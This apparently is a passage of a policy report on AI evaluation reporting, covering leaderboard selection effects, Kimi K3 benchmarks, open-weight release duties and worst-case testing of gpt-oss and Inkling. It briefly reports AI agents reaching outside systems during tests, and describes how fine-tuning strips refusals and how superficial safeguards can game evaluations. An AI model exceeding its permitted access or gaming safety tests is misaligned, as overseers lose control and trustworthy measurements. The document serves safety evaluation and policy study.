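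The more important dispute is over the size of the selection effect. Singh and colleagues give two different results for their simulation, a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one place and about 50 points from testing twenty in another. Arena replied that the size of the gain depended on a spread of scores the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a developer testing 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the gain would fade as new votes came in.

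Arena also said that the scores of Cohere's identical copies differed by no more than chance would produce. That is correct, but the same chance variation gives private testing its advantage, because a developer that can submit many versions is more likely to get a high score by luck. The reported margins for the two copies were about ±22 points. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error was about 11 points, close to the figure in the example above.

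So the effect is probably much smaller than 100 points, but large enough to matter for rankings. On the usual chess-style scale, a model rated d points higher should win 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of its comparisons, so an 11-point lead means winning about 51.6% of them. Few users would notice that difference, but developers advertise their rank, and in Cohere's experiment a 17-point difference corresponded to four places.

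Arena promised to mark a new model's score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes, if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel. A developer that tested exactly ten would not get the label, although the selection effect could still be 15 points at first. Arena had originally responded that it published only the score of the model a developer released. Willison found this disappointing because Arena ignored the paper's main point, that developers could pick the best of dozens of unpublished results. Llama 4 was also an exception to that rule, because the experimental version on the leaderboard was never released.

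### What outsiders found in Kimi K3

Arena ratings also shaped the first news about K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) supported its headline mainly with K3's first place in Arena's ranking for front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) and its place above Opus 4.8 in the text ranking. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* gives the front-end scores as 1,679 for K3 and 1,631 for Fable 5. By the formula above, voters would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57% of the time. The lead was real, and K3 was the first Chinese model to top that ranking, but this is weak evidence of how well it does other kinds of work.

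Moonshot had been more modest than the headline, admitting in its launch post that K3 trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and that users would notice the gap. A day later, Artificial Analysis (2026) also ranked K3 third behind those two models, with a score of 57 on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests.

The firm also found problems that Moonshot's table did not show. On a test of factual knowledge, K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for its predecessor, K2.6. But when it did not answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer 51% of the time instead of declining to answer, up from 39%. On AA-Briefcase, K3 averaged $10.57 and 56 minutes per task, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

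K3's clearest weakness was advanced mathematics, which Moonshot had left out. The Decoder reported figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that K3 solved about 39% of the problems in the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Some American models scored close to 90%. scaling01 noted that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) also mentions a British government test that found K3 far behind in cyber skills.

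Estimates of how far K3 lagged the best American models depend on how the tests are combined. Using the Artificial Analysis index, scaling01 estimated a lag of about a month and a half. The estimate rose to 4.4 to 5.3 months with a preliminary score calculated by Epoch AI's method, which accounts for each test's difficulty and includes more mathematics. scaling01 considers Epoch AI's method the better guide to general ability and the Artificial Analysis index the better guide to everyday usefulness. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed about six months and expected K3 to do worse in practice than on benchmarks, partly because Moonshot had run them all at maximum effort.

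Later results support the point about effort. A chart Willison described puts K3's low-effort mode at about 50 or less on the Artificial Analysis index, compared with 57 at maximum effort. Someone who chose K3 for its launch scores and then used low-effort mode would get a noticeably weaker model.

Moonshot's results were close to Artificial Analysis's on four tests that both ran, so the evidence here doesn't suggest that Moonshot invented its numbers. K3 scored 93.5% in both cases on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and its two scores on MMMU-Pro, which asks questions about images, were almost the same. Artificial Analysis measured a lower score than Moonshot on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but a higher one on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions (46.9% against 43.5%).

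### What makes a score checkable

To repeat a test, an outsider needs to know exactly what the developer did. Moonshot's model card for K3 contains much but not all of this information.

| Detail | Why it matters | What Moonshot gives for K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | Questions, graders and scoring rules change | Versions, subsets or dates for many tests |
| Prompts | Wording and answer format affect scores | A few procedures, but no full prompts |
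| Effort and sampling settings | More effort usually means better answers | Given for all of K3's results |
| Software around the model | The harness supplies tools and manages memory | Named for most coding tests and some agentic ones |
| Number of runs | Answers vary from one attempt to the next | Three or five for vision tests, three for PostTrainBench, usually missing elsewhere |
| Error bars | A small lead may be chance | None |
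| Overlap check | The model may have memorised answers | None |

Version numbers matter because a model's score can change when a benchmark is revised. K3's model card listed a score of 33.4% on τ³-Banking, a test of customer service tasks at a bank, using a figure from Artificial Analysis. After Artificial Analysis revised the test in August, its page listed 46.0% for the same model. Reporting error bars depends more on willingness than on technical difficulty. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, published 95% confidence intervals when it compared K3's cyber skills with those of other models, and warned that K3's interval was wide because it came from only 41 tasks.

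Several standards besides the original model card proposal cover some of these details. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, requires authors to complete a checklist that covers experimental settings and error bars, but companies don't have to submit launch posts to a conference. STREAM, proposed in 2025, covers the model version, test settings, number of runs and uncertainty, but it was written for tests of chemical and biological risk. No widely used standard sets the same requirements for coding or mathematics scores in a launch table.

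Like Qwen, Moonshot has adopted the model card but not its error bars, and its notes on K3 don't refer to any outside reporting standard. It did make models easier to compare by using more outside test results. In the launch post, it credited an outside tester for K3's own score on only two tests. In the later model card, it used outside results for both K3 and its rivals on at least ten.

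## Is reporting evaluations part of releasing a model responsibly?

Moonshot's notes on Kimi K3 helped outsiders judge how well the model writes code, but its launch table left out tests of skills relevant to biological, chemical and cyber attacks. Most customers wouldn't miss those tests. The omission matters more if a company that publishes weights also has a duty to tell people who aren't its customers what harm the model could do.

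### The argument

The case for such a duty runs as follows.

1. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot take them back.
2. The filters and monitoring that a host runs do not travel with the weights, and users can strip out the refusals that do.
3. People who build on the model inherit its risks but know less about it than its developer does.
4. Outsiders can judge a claim that the release is safe only on published evidence.
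5. Anyone who imposes a serious and irreversible risk on other people owes them the evidence they need to judge it.

Therefore a developer that publishes weights should also publish its evaluations of the model's risks.

The first four premises are factual and the last is moral. Without the moral premise, the argument would show only that evaluation reports are useful. The word "serious" also limits the conclusion, since a small model that can barely draft an email poses no serious risk.

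Few people dispute that releasing a model's weights is irreversible. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two cases from OpenAI. In April 2025, outside testers found that an updated version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. It would not be able to do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

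The loss of hosted safeguards is more a matter of degree. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, note that safeguards on closed models also fail, and that customers can weaken them where a company allows fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own data. They add that cloud services hosting open models know which models their customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them. That monitoring would not cover copies people run on their own computers.

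Downstream developers lack information about the models they adapt. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals without the firm noticing. If the original developer later fixes a flaw, the fix reaches only those who install it. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) add in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that companies train models partly on text written by other models, so a model may have learned its way of refusing from another company's system. A downstream developer usually can't find this out unless the original developer discloses it.

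The premise about published evidence is too strong. A government tester or a hired auditor can judge a model in private, and after release anyone can run their own tests. But a private verdict requires everyone else to trust the tester, and at the moment of release most outsiders have only the published evidence. OpenAI published harmful fine-tuning tests of gpt-oss when it released the model in August 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel observe that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss and presented no comparable evaluations. Those companies may also have judged their releases safe, but "we can only take their word for it".

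A critic could instead reject the moral premise by comparing a model to a chemistry textbook, whose publisher owes nobody a study of how criminals might use it. But unlike a textbook's contents, a model's abilities can't be learned by reading what was released, and on release day the developer may be the only one who has measured them.

### Testing, publishing and withholding

Calls for responsible release often combine three duties: to test a model before releasing it, to publish the results, and to withhold the model if it fails. Developers have met some of these duties without the others. In 2019 OpenAI published evidence that extremists could retrain GPT-2 but still released the full model. In 2023 Meta held back one version of Llama 2 because the company had not had enough time to test it.

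Different writers also stress different duties. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence, focuses mainly on testing and advises developers not to release open weights without evaluating the risks, including the risk that bad actors will fine-tune the model and remove its protections. Kapoor and colleagues focus on publishing, and ask developers to disclose which safety practices they follow and which they leave to downstream developers, because nobody has settled who is responsible for what. MacCarthy's *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) goes furthest and calls for the government to bar models that fail an assessment.

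A test protects the public only if its result can change the decision to release. Publishing the result lets others check both the testing and the decision, but it doesn't replace testing properly or withholding a model that shouldn't be released. If a developer published a finding that its model gave real help with growing a dangerous virus and then released the weights, it would be acting badly even though it had reported honestly.

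The duty to withhold a model is the hardest to make effective, because competitors may not accept the same duty. Özcan and colleagues (2025) note that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A ban faces a similar problem. MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that weights spread worldwide within minutes and that a US ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers. MacCarthy replies that most people download weights from sites like Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, all of which US law can reach. He accepts that foreign servers and companies are a gap, and thinks closing it would take cooperation with China.

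This reply works best for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that serving and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, so fewer people can use a forbidden copy. The reply works badly for a model that runs on a home computer. Publishing results depends much less on what others do, since a developer can publish them even if no competitor does.

### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's reply

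In the summer of 2026 the public argument about open weights was mostly about bans. According to PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models appeared about a week before the main exchange. On July 24 companies responded with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir, signed it that day. The number of signatories rose to 77 three days later and, by Microsoft's count, to more than 270 by August 3. Google and OpenAI joined over the first weekend. That left Anthropic as the only leading AI developer that had declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

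The companies conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that closed models carry risks too, because outsiders may be unable to detect their failures and everyone comes to depend on a few providers. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers already use, and that many teams examining an open model will find and fix more faults than one company would. The companies wanted safety rules tied to demonstrated harms and asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".

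In Anthropic's reply, posted on July 27, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and agreed that they widen access and give customers more control. But he wanted mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He welcomed industry proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

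The safety disagreement is over whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thought it at least as likely to help attackers more, citing biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years to produce and distribute even when governments hurry. The companies cited cybersecurity, where a defender can use the same model to find a flaw and repair it. Both sides could be right about their own field, which is a reason to report results separately for each kind of harm.

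Amodei wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions. Testing can settle them only in part, because testers can measure how much a model helps a novice but not how fast a country would make a vaccine.

Both sides have commercial interests, since many signatories sell chips, cloud computing or products built on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Neither text settles whether developers should report their evaluations. The companies relied on public scrutiny but did not promise to publish their own evaluations, and Amodei left open who would see the test results and what would happen to a model that failed. OpenAI's publication of its gpt-oss tests suggests that a company could sign the letter and still accept a duty to report.

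The companies' preference for rules tied to demonstrated harms is harder to reconcile with the fact that releasing weights can't be undone, because copies have already spread by the time a harm has been demonstrated. Özcan and colleagues made this point in their report when they warned against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

### Can't outsiders test the weights themselves?

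One objection to any duty to report, implicit in the companies' letter, is that anyone can download an open model and test it, so the developer's own report may add little. Having the weights does help outside testers. Tse and colleagues note that they can attack a downloaded model with the same tools criminals would use, which they can't do through a company's website.

The main difficulty is timing, because outsiders usually get the weights only when everybody else does. Their results can warn users but come too late to stop a release. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that weights make some kinds of transparency possible without guaranteeing them. Somebody must have the skill, money and motivation to examine the model, and Tse and colleagues likewise call this benefit "not automatic". Outsiders may also face legal risk. Casper and colleagues report that some major open-weight developers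 do not consistently protect good-faith safety researchers from legal action, and that some add legal terms or technical obstacles that hinder the work.

Outsiders also can't learn everything about a model from its weights. Casper and colleagues give the example of filtering, where a developer removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. Some studies found that filtering greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological weapons topics, but OpenAI's researchers found it ineffective for gpt-oss. It is hard to tell why the results differ, partly because developers often leave out of their model cards how much text they removed and how much computing power they used to filter it. This is one reason Casper and colleagues ask for openness about methods, evaluations and risk management as well as weights. They are concerned that the field can't learn which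 safeguards work if each company keeps its results to itself.

Outside testing reduces what a developer must report about ordinary abilities, because others will measure those within days. The developer must still report what it knew about dangerous abilities before release and how it made the model. How much outsiders have contributed in practice is a separate empirical question.

### The cost to small developers

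Large companies can pay for a safety team, but a university group may have only two students and a grant, so a heavy reporting rule could push small developers out and leave the market to closed firms. Kapoor and colleagues warned of this in 2024. They were most concerned about rules that would make developers responsible for what downstream users do, which open developers have little ability to see or prevent.

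Another version of this worry comes from legal scholars, who have found that compulsory disclosures such as privacy notices often fail to inform anyone, impose costs and crowd out more useful information. Chae and colleagues reply that those notices go to ordinary consumers, while model cards go to people with technical skill. They also suggest that weak voluntary disclosure may invite stricter regulation later. Their first reply is only partly convincing, because many hobbyists download models too. They sensibly conclude from the criticism that the form should be short.

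A duty to report what one did is much easier to meet than a duty to prevent what others do. A university group can write down in an afternoon which model it started from, which tests it ran and which risks it did not examine. Adding "we did not test for help with cyberattacks" takes almost no effort, and without it readers cannot tell whether the developer ran such a test. Testing for dangerous abilities is expensive, but developers of weak models have little reason to do it. Amodei's proposed exemption and the lighter treatment that Tse and colleagues give to models well below the frontier both reflect this.

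What a developer spends on training is a rough guide to how much safety testing it can afford. Kapoor and colleagues estimated that training the Llama 2 series would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 cloud prices. A developer with that budget can pay for serious safety tests. The guide is only rough because a team can now make a capable model more cheaply by training it on a stronger model's outputs.

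### Could a report help an attacker?

A detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities might help a criminal choose which model to download, especially if the criminal can compare it with similar reports on other models. If the report included the testers' prompts or their harmful training data, it could also save the criminal some work.

Developers can avoid much of this by reporting how well the model did, against which comparison and after what kind of modification, while sharing the prompts, answers and fine-tuning data only with vetted testers. Withholding the results also protects less than it would for a closed model, because an attacker who has the weights can measure the model directly. Secrecy mainly delays that attacker, while depriving the many honest users who would never run such a test of the information.

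Even the headline finding of an evaluation may be dangerous to publish, for example that a model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. Releasing that model would be more dangerous, so the developer should withhold the weights. The decision is harder if the model is already public when someone discovers the ability. A short delay in publishing the finding then makes sense, so that governments and affected companies hear first.

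### Safety-washing

Safety-washing means using safety reports to look responsible without reducing risk. Developers write their own model cards and have an incentive to make themselves look good. Chae and colleagues found that safety sections often give general warnings, such as that the model may produce harmful content, but don't describe what the developer tested or how the model failed. These warnings apply to every language model, and nobody can check them.

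A precise refusal rate can also mislead, because it applies only to the model as released. Casper and colleagues warn that without shared tests of modified models, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that do well in evaluations.

Open models are worth testing even though anyone can remove their guardrails, which some people think makes testing pointless. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its guardrails removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy argues that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. A stronger argument for testing is that a worst-case evaluation would measure whether such an answer is correct, which MacCarthy does not report.

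Chae and colleagues hope that selective disclosure will become harder if a developer has to keep its model card, usage policy and licence consistent. That seems optimistic, because a company can write three consistent and equally flattering documents. Their other suggestion, outside audits, is better. Open weights also help, since outsiders can check any specific claim. Safety-washing is therefore a good reason to demand specific reports and some outside checking. It would justify having no reports only if vague ones did more harm than none, which could happen if readers took them as proof of safety.

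### Marginal risk

The objection that has most influenced actual releases is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. If people can already get the information a new model provides from search engines or recent models, a long safety report seems a waste of effort.

Kapoor and colleagues set out the standard version of this idea, a six-step assessment for each kind of misuse. An analyst first identifies the threat and who would carry it out, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then gives the evidence that open models add to the risk, estimates how easily society could defend against the added risk, and states the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the analyses incomplete.

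They then assessed two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk from automated searches for software flaws to be low, since attackers already had other tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged the marginal risk from fake sexual images of real people to be considerable, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict particular individuals, and many of those models ran on a phone or laptop. They made the judgement about software flaws in February 2024, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. MacCarthy describes incidents from 2026 in which AI agents reached outside systems during tests, so an analyst would have to redo that assessment.

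The six steps don't justify withholding evaluations, because a developer can show that its model adds little risk only by comparing it with the alternatives and publishing the comparison. Kapoor and colleagues also say that their framework is not complete enough to determine whether a model should be released. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

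Judgments about a release's added risk depend on which models it is compared with. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, a standard that Özcan and colleagues criticize in their opinion article as "a moving target". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites results from a test of practical biological knowledge. On that test, gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. By that comparison, the release added little risk. But the best models on the test were also within five points of OpenAI's estimate of human expert performance. Readers need both facts, and a statement about marginal risk alone would omit the second.

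The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new release raises an attacker's chance of success by 5% relative to the one before. No single release looks important, but after 15 of them the chance has roughly doubled (1.05^15 ≈ 2.08). If each developer compares its model only with the latest one, none of their evaluations will show this increase.

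Marginal risk, as Kapoor and colleagues use the term, is also limited to deliberate misuse. It doesn't cover a hospital or bank that builds on a model in good faith and needs to know where the model fails. A model that adds nothing to the risk of terrorism may still give wrong drug doses. The objection therefore justifies a shorter report on weapons, but it doesn't apply to reporting ordinary failures.

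### Usage policies and licences beside the card

Even a good model card only informs its readers, and Chae and colleagues argue that it can't limit how a model is used or assign responsibility when something goes wrong. They reviewed 500 popular models and propose using three documents together: a model card to supply information, an acceptable-use policy to list forbidden uses, and a licence to make that policy legally binding.

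These documents often conflict. Alibaba has published a usage policy for its Qwen models but doesn't mention it in the model cards or licences. Most Qwen models carry the Apache 2.0 licence, and Chae and colleagues think a separate policy has little legal force beside such a permissive licence. American courts have also tended to doubt terms that a website merely links to, if users had no real notice of them.

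Their proposed safety card prioritises a model's origins, including any models whose outputs helped train it, and its behaviour under realistic misuse. Benchmark scores would be optional. They would also rewrite Apache 2.0 for models, making the usage policy part of the licence and setting clear terms on using a model's outputs to train another. BigScience's licence for BLOOM was an early step in this direction.

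Such a package would help honest firms learn what they may do and what the developer has already checked, but it would do little against criminals. According to Özcan and colleagues, Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models even though the licence forbade military use. Since open developers seldom learn of violations, Chae and colleagues suggest that hosting sites should remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Developers who adopted the new licence could not call their models open source under the standard definition, because the Open Source Initiative, which maintains it, does not approve licences that restrict fields of use. The legal basis of any licence is also uncertain, because courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights.

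Developers can report evaluations without solving these legal problems. A full safety card is just as informative under an ordinary Apache licence.

### How much reporting, and from whom?

The duty to report evaluations is easiest to defend if it grows with a model's ability to do serious harm. Tse and colleagues already scale testing this way, asking for the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit when a release would exceed the best closed models, standard tests when it would match them, and simpler measures when it would fall well below them. The table adapts their scheme to reporting.

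| Model | What the developer should publish with the weights | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Any public model, including a student's | Its origins, the tests run and their settings, known limits, and the risks not tested | Not needed |
| About as capable as the best open-weight models in a dangerous skill | All of the above, plus worst-case results for that skill, compared with existing models and human experts, with margins of error | Desirable |
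| More capable than any open-weight model in a dangerous skill | All of the above, plus the rules for withholding it and the reasons for releasing it | Needed, with full access to the weights and a public summary |

Someone who adapts an existing model can rely on the original developer's report and describe only what changed. Tse and colleagues recommend retesting the affected parts after any material change in training data, methods or tools. By that standard, a firm that fine-tunes a model to write poetry would have little to add, while one that trains it on hacking exercises would need to report new cyber test results.

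Such tests take time, which is an argument for staged release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI, the Chinese developer that co-wrote their framework, handled its GLM-5.3 model in August 2026. Vetted security partners evaluated it first, then Z.AI widened access and opened an API, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but the order is right, because Z.AI got each result while it could still change its plans.

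A relative scale also needs a fixed threshold. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If a developer looks only at the distance to the frontier, a model that deserved the strictest treatment this year will count as ordinary next year, even if nobody has become better protected. For example, a model that gives novices as much help in making a pathogen as an expert adviser would should trigger the full report, however many other models can do the same. The threshold should rise only when there is evidence that defences have improved, such as through wider screening of DNA orders.

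## What should be tested when anyone can change the model?

A developer that agrees to report its model's dangerous abilities must decide which version to test. For a hosted model, the released version is the natural choice because users can't reach any other. With open weights, an attacker may run a modified version. Testing without the host's filters, as DeepSeek's framework now requires for downloadable models, is a start, but it leaves the model's own refusals in place.

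### What a refusal rate leaves out

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests a new open-weight model before release, and the model refuses 98% of harmful requests. It scores 25 out of 100 on a hazard test, a set of questions that someone building a weapon would need to answer. The developer then removes the refusals from a copy and trains it further on the subject. The copy scores 43, compared with 40 for the best open-weight model already available.

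| Figure | What a reader learns | What a reader still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| 98% of harmful requests refused | How the model treats people who use it unaltered | How much it could help someone who removes the refusals |
| 25 on the hazard test, as released | How much help those people would get on this subject | Whether the model lacks the knowledge or declined to share it |
| 43 after further training | Roughly how much help a skilled attacker could get | Whether attackers can already get as much elsewhere |
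| 40 for the best existing open model | What attackers already have | How high that model would score after the same training |

The estimated marginal risk is 3 points, the difference between the modified model's score of 43 and the best open rival's 40. Testing only the released version, which scored 25, would have understated the danger by 18 points. Comparing that 25 with the rival's 40 is misleading. A launch post could truthfully report that the new model refuses 98% of harmful requests and scores 15 points below its best open rival on a hazard test, and many readers would conclude that the release was harmless.

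The 3-point lead is a fair comparison only if testers worked equally hard to raise both models' scores. If the older model scores 40 as released but would reach 46 with the same further training, the new model adds nothing. If each score has a margin of error of 4 points, the difference has a margin of about 5.7 (√(4² + 4²)), so a 3-point lead could easily be noise. The lead also doesn't show how either model compares with human experts.

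The refusal rate is still worth publishing for schools or shops that will run the model unmodified and want to know what their pupils or customers could get it to produce.

### gpt-oss: the delay and the imagined attacker

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay to the release of gpt-oss, the company's first open-weight language model since GPT-2. According to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*, Altman said the company needed time to "run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas" and did not know how long this would take. Aidan Clark, a research leader at OpenAI, explained, "This one can't be deprecated." The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported both statements. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on August 5.

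OpenAI also published a study of what an attacker could turn the larger model into, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, data on the chosen subject and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's best internal training methods. They made one copy that no longer refused requests, and others that also had further training in biology or hacking. OpenAI did not release any of these copies.

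OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers at least 96.7% of the time in every category of an older set of forbidden requests. On a harder set that resembles real conversations, the figure for non-violent crime was 69.2%. Wallace and colleagues found that further training could bring the refusal rate close to zero while the model kept its score on a test of graduate-level science.

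One of their biology tests, Gryphon Free Response, asks long questions about five stages of making a biological weapon. The released model scored 0 because it refused to answer, but the altered copy beat the human expert baseline of about 20%. A reader who saw only the first score would have concluded that the model lacked this knowledge.

### Biology

The main biology tests covered practical knowledge as well as facts. Wallace and colleagues compared the altered gpt-oss-120b with human experts, with o3 (then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models) and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking.

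| Test | What the model has to do | Against human experts | Against other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Answer long questions about making a biological weapon | Above the baseline | Below o3, no clear difference from the open models |
| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on know-how that people seldom write down | Above the 80th percentile of experts (63%), no higher than their consensus answer (80%) | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
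| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a published laboratory procedure | Below the median expert (42%) | Below o3, slightly above DeepSeek |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find the error in an unpublished procedure | Below the 80th percentile (36.4%) | Below o3, clearly above the open models |

So the altered model knew a great deal but was worse than experts at troubleshooting experiments, a large part of laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, ran four more tests. On average, the altered model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

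These results can't simply be subtracted as in the invented example, because Wallace and colleagues altered only their own model. They lacked the capacity to alter every rival, and acknowledged that this understated the rivals' worst-case capabilities. The altered model's lead therefore probably overstates the marginal risk. As a check, they compared gpt-oss as released, without web access, with the open rivals as released. On most tests, at least one rival scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The marginal risk is small if further training helps all these models by similar amounts, which is plausible but untested.

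The results also depended on which models gpt-oss was compared with. OpenAI began with DeepSeek R1-0528 as its main comparison and added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through testing. SecureBio had already finished its analysis, so it compared gpt-oss only with DeepSeek. OpenAI relied partly on the two newer models to conclude that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. If OpenAI had finished testing a few weeks earlier, gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance.

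### Hacking

Wallace and colleagues tested cybersecurity skills with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately flawed system to find hidden text. They counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. On professional-level challenges, the specially trained copy did slightly better than the original model, but the gain was within the margin of error, and the copy scored 3 percentage points below o3. They also built five simulated networks in which the model had to carry out an attack from start to finish, and every model scored 0% without hints.

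Further training helped less with hacking than with biology. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too early. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts against software on a private computer, but would risk discovery on a live system.

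The study compared these results only with o3, a closed model, so it does not estimate how much gpt-oss added to the hacking help available from open models. The case for release, as far as hacking was concerned, rested on the model's low absolute ability. That argument was reasonable in August 2025, but it would not hold for a stronger model.

### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked three outsiders to review its methods: the computer scientist Daniel Kang, SecureBio, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers marked urgent.

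In a later post, METR (2025) said it had made 17 of the recommendations, six of them urgent. One request exposed a faulty version of ProtocolQA that had set scores too high, and OpenAI corrected it and retested all the models. Another reviewer proposed dropping ProtocolQA from the decision because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly, but OpenAI declined. That choice could have mattered a great deal because, as METR noted, o3 had already beaten experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and had fallen short only on ProtocolQA, although it also fell below the expert threshold on the newer TroubleshootingBench.

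Reviewers could suggest only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether it should release the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's post. METR removed one reference to a confidential draft at OpenAI's request, but said its conclusions had not changed.

OpenAI assessed the test results under its safety framework, which rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help with creating known biological threats. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the altered gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to release. The model card opens with the two questions Wallace and colleagues had tried to answer, whether an attacker could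 push the model to High and whether it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. An appendix lists the reviewers' recommendations that OpenAI adopted and the urgent ones it rejected, with reasons.

Nobody outside OpenAI could see the threshold for High. METR asked for clear criteria, including which expert baselines a model would have to beat, and OpenAI replied that it made a holistic judgment. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them or explain how it had set them. METR classed this urgent recommendation as only partly addressed and the other five as implemented.

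The worst-case study also left out gpt-oss-20b. Testing the larger model first made sense because it is more capable, but gpt-oss-20b runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory, so it is the one most people could alter at home.

### Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released Inkling on July 15, 2026. It previewed a lighter model, Inkling-Small, at the same time but planned to finish testing before releasing its weights, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). It released those weights on July 30.

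A day later, Thinking Machines explained its approach to release in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Hacking was a more serious worry than it had been for gpt-oss. The company pointed to Anthropic's April 2026 report that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws and written working attacks without human guidance. Thinking Machines didn't claim that Inkling could do this. Because Inkling was not at the frontier, the company mainly asked whether releasing it would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models.

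It considered that question important but not sufficient, and also asked whether the model's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising and running it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. Comparing test scores would miss this. Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026) reports nearly equal scores for the two models on the Artificial Analysis index, 40 for the small one and 41 for the large one. In their compressed forms, though, the small model needs at least 180 gigabytes of graphics memory and the large one at least 600. If two models are equally able, more attackers can use the one that is cheaper to run, so a developer shouldn't assume that tests of its biggest model cover the rest of the family.

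The company's own tests fell into three groups. The first covered whether the model had dangerous knowledge about weapons and hacking, and whether it could use that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered requests for harmful content, including when the model was acting as an agent. The third mixed harmful prompts with harmless look-alikes in 17 languages, using text, images and audio. The company reports that Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models in all three.

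Four outside organisations had access before release:

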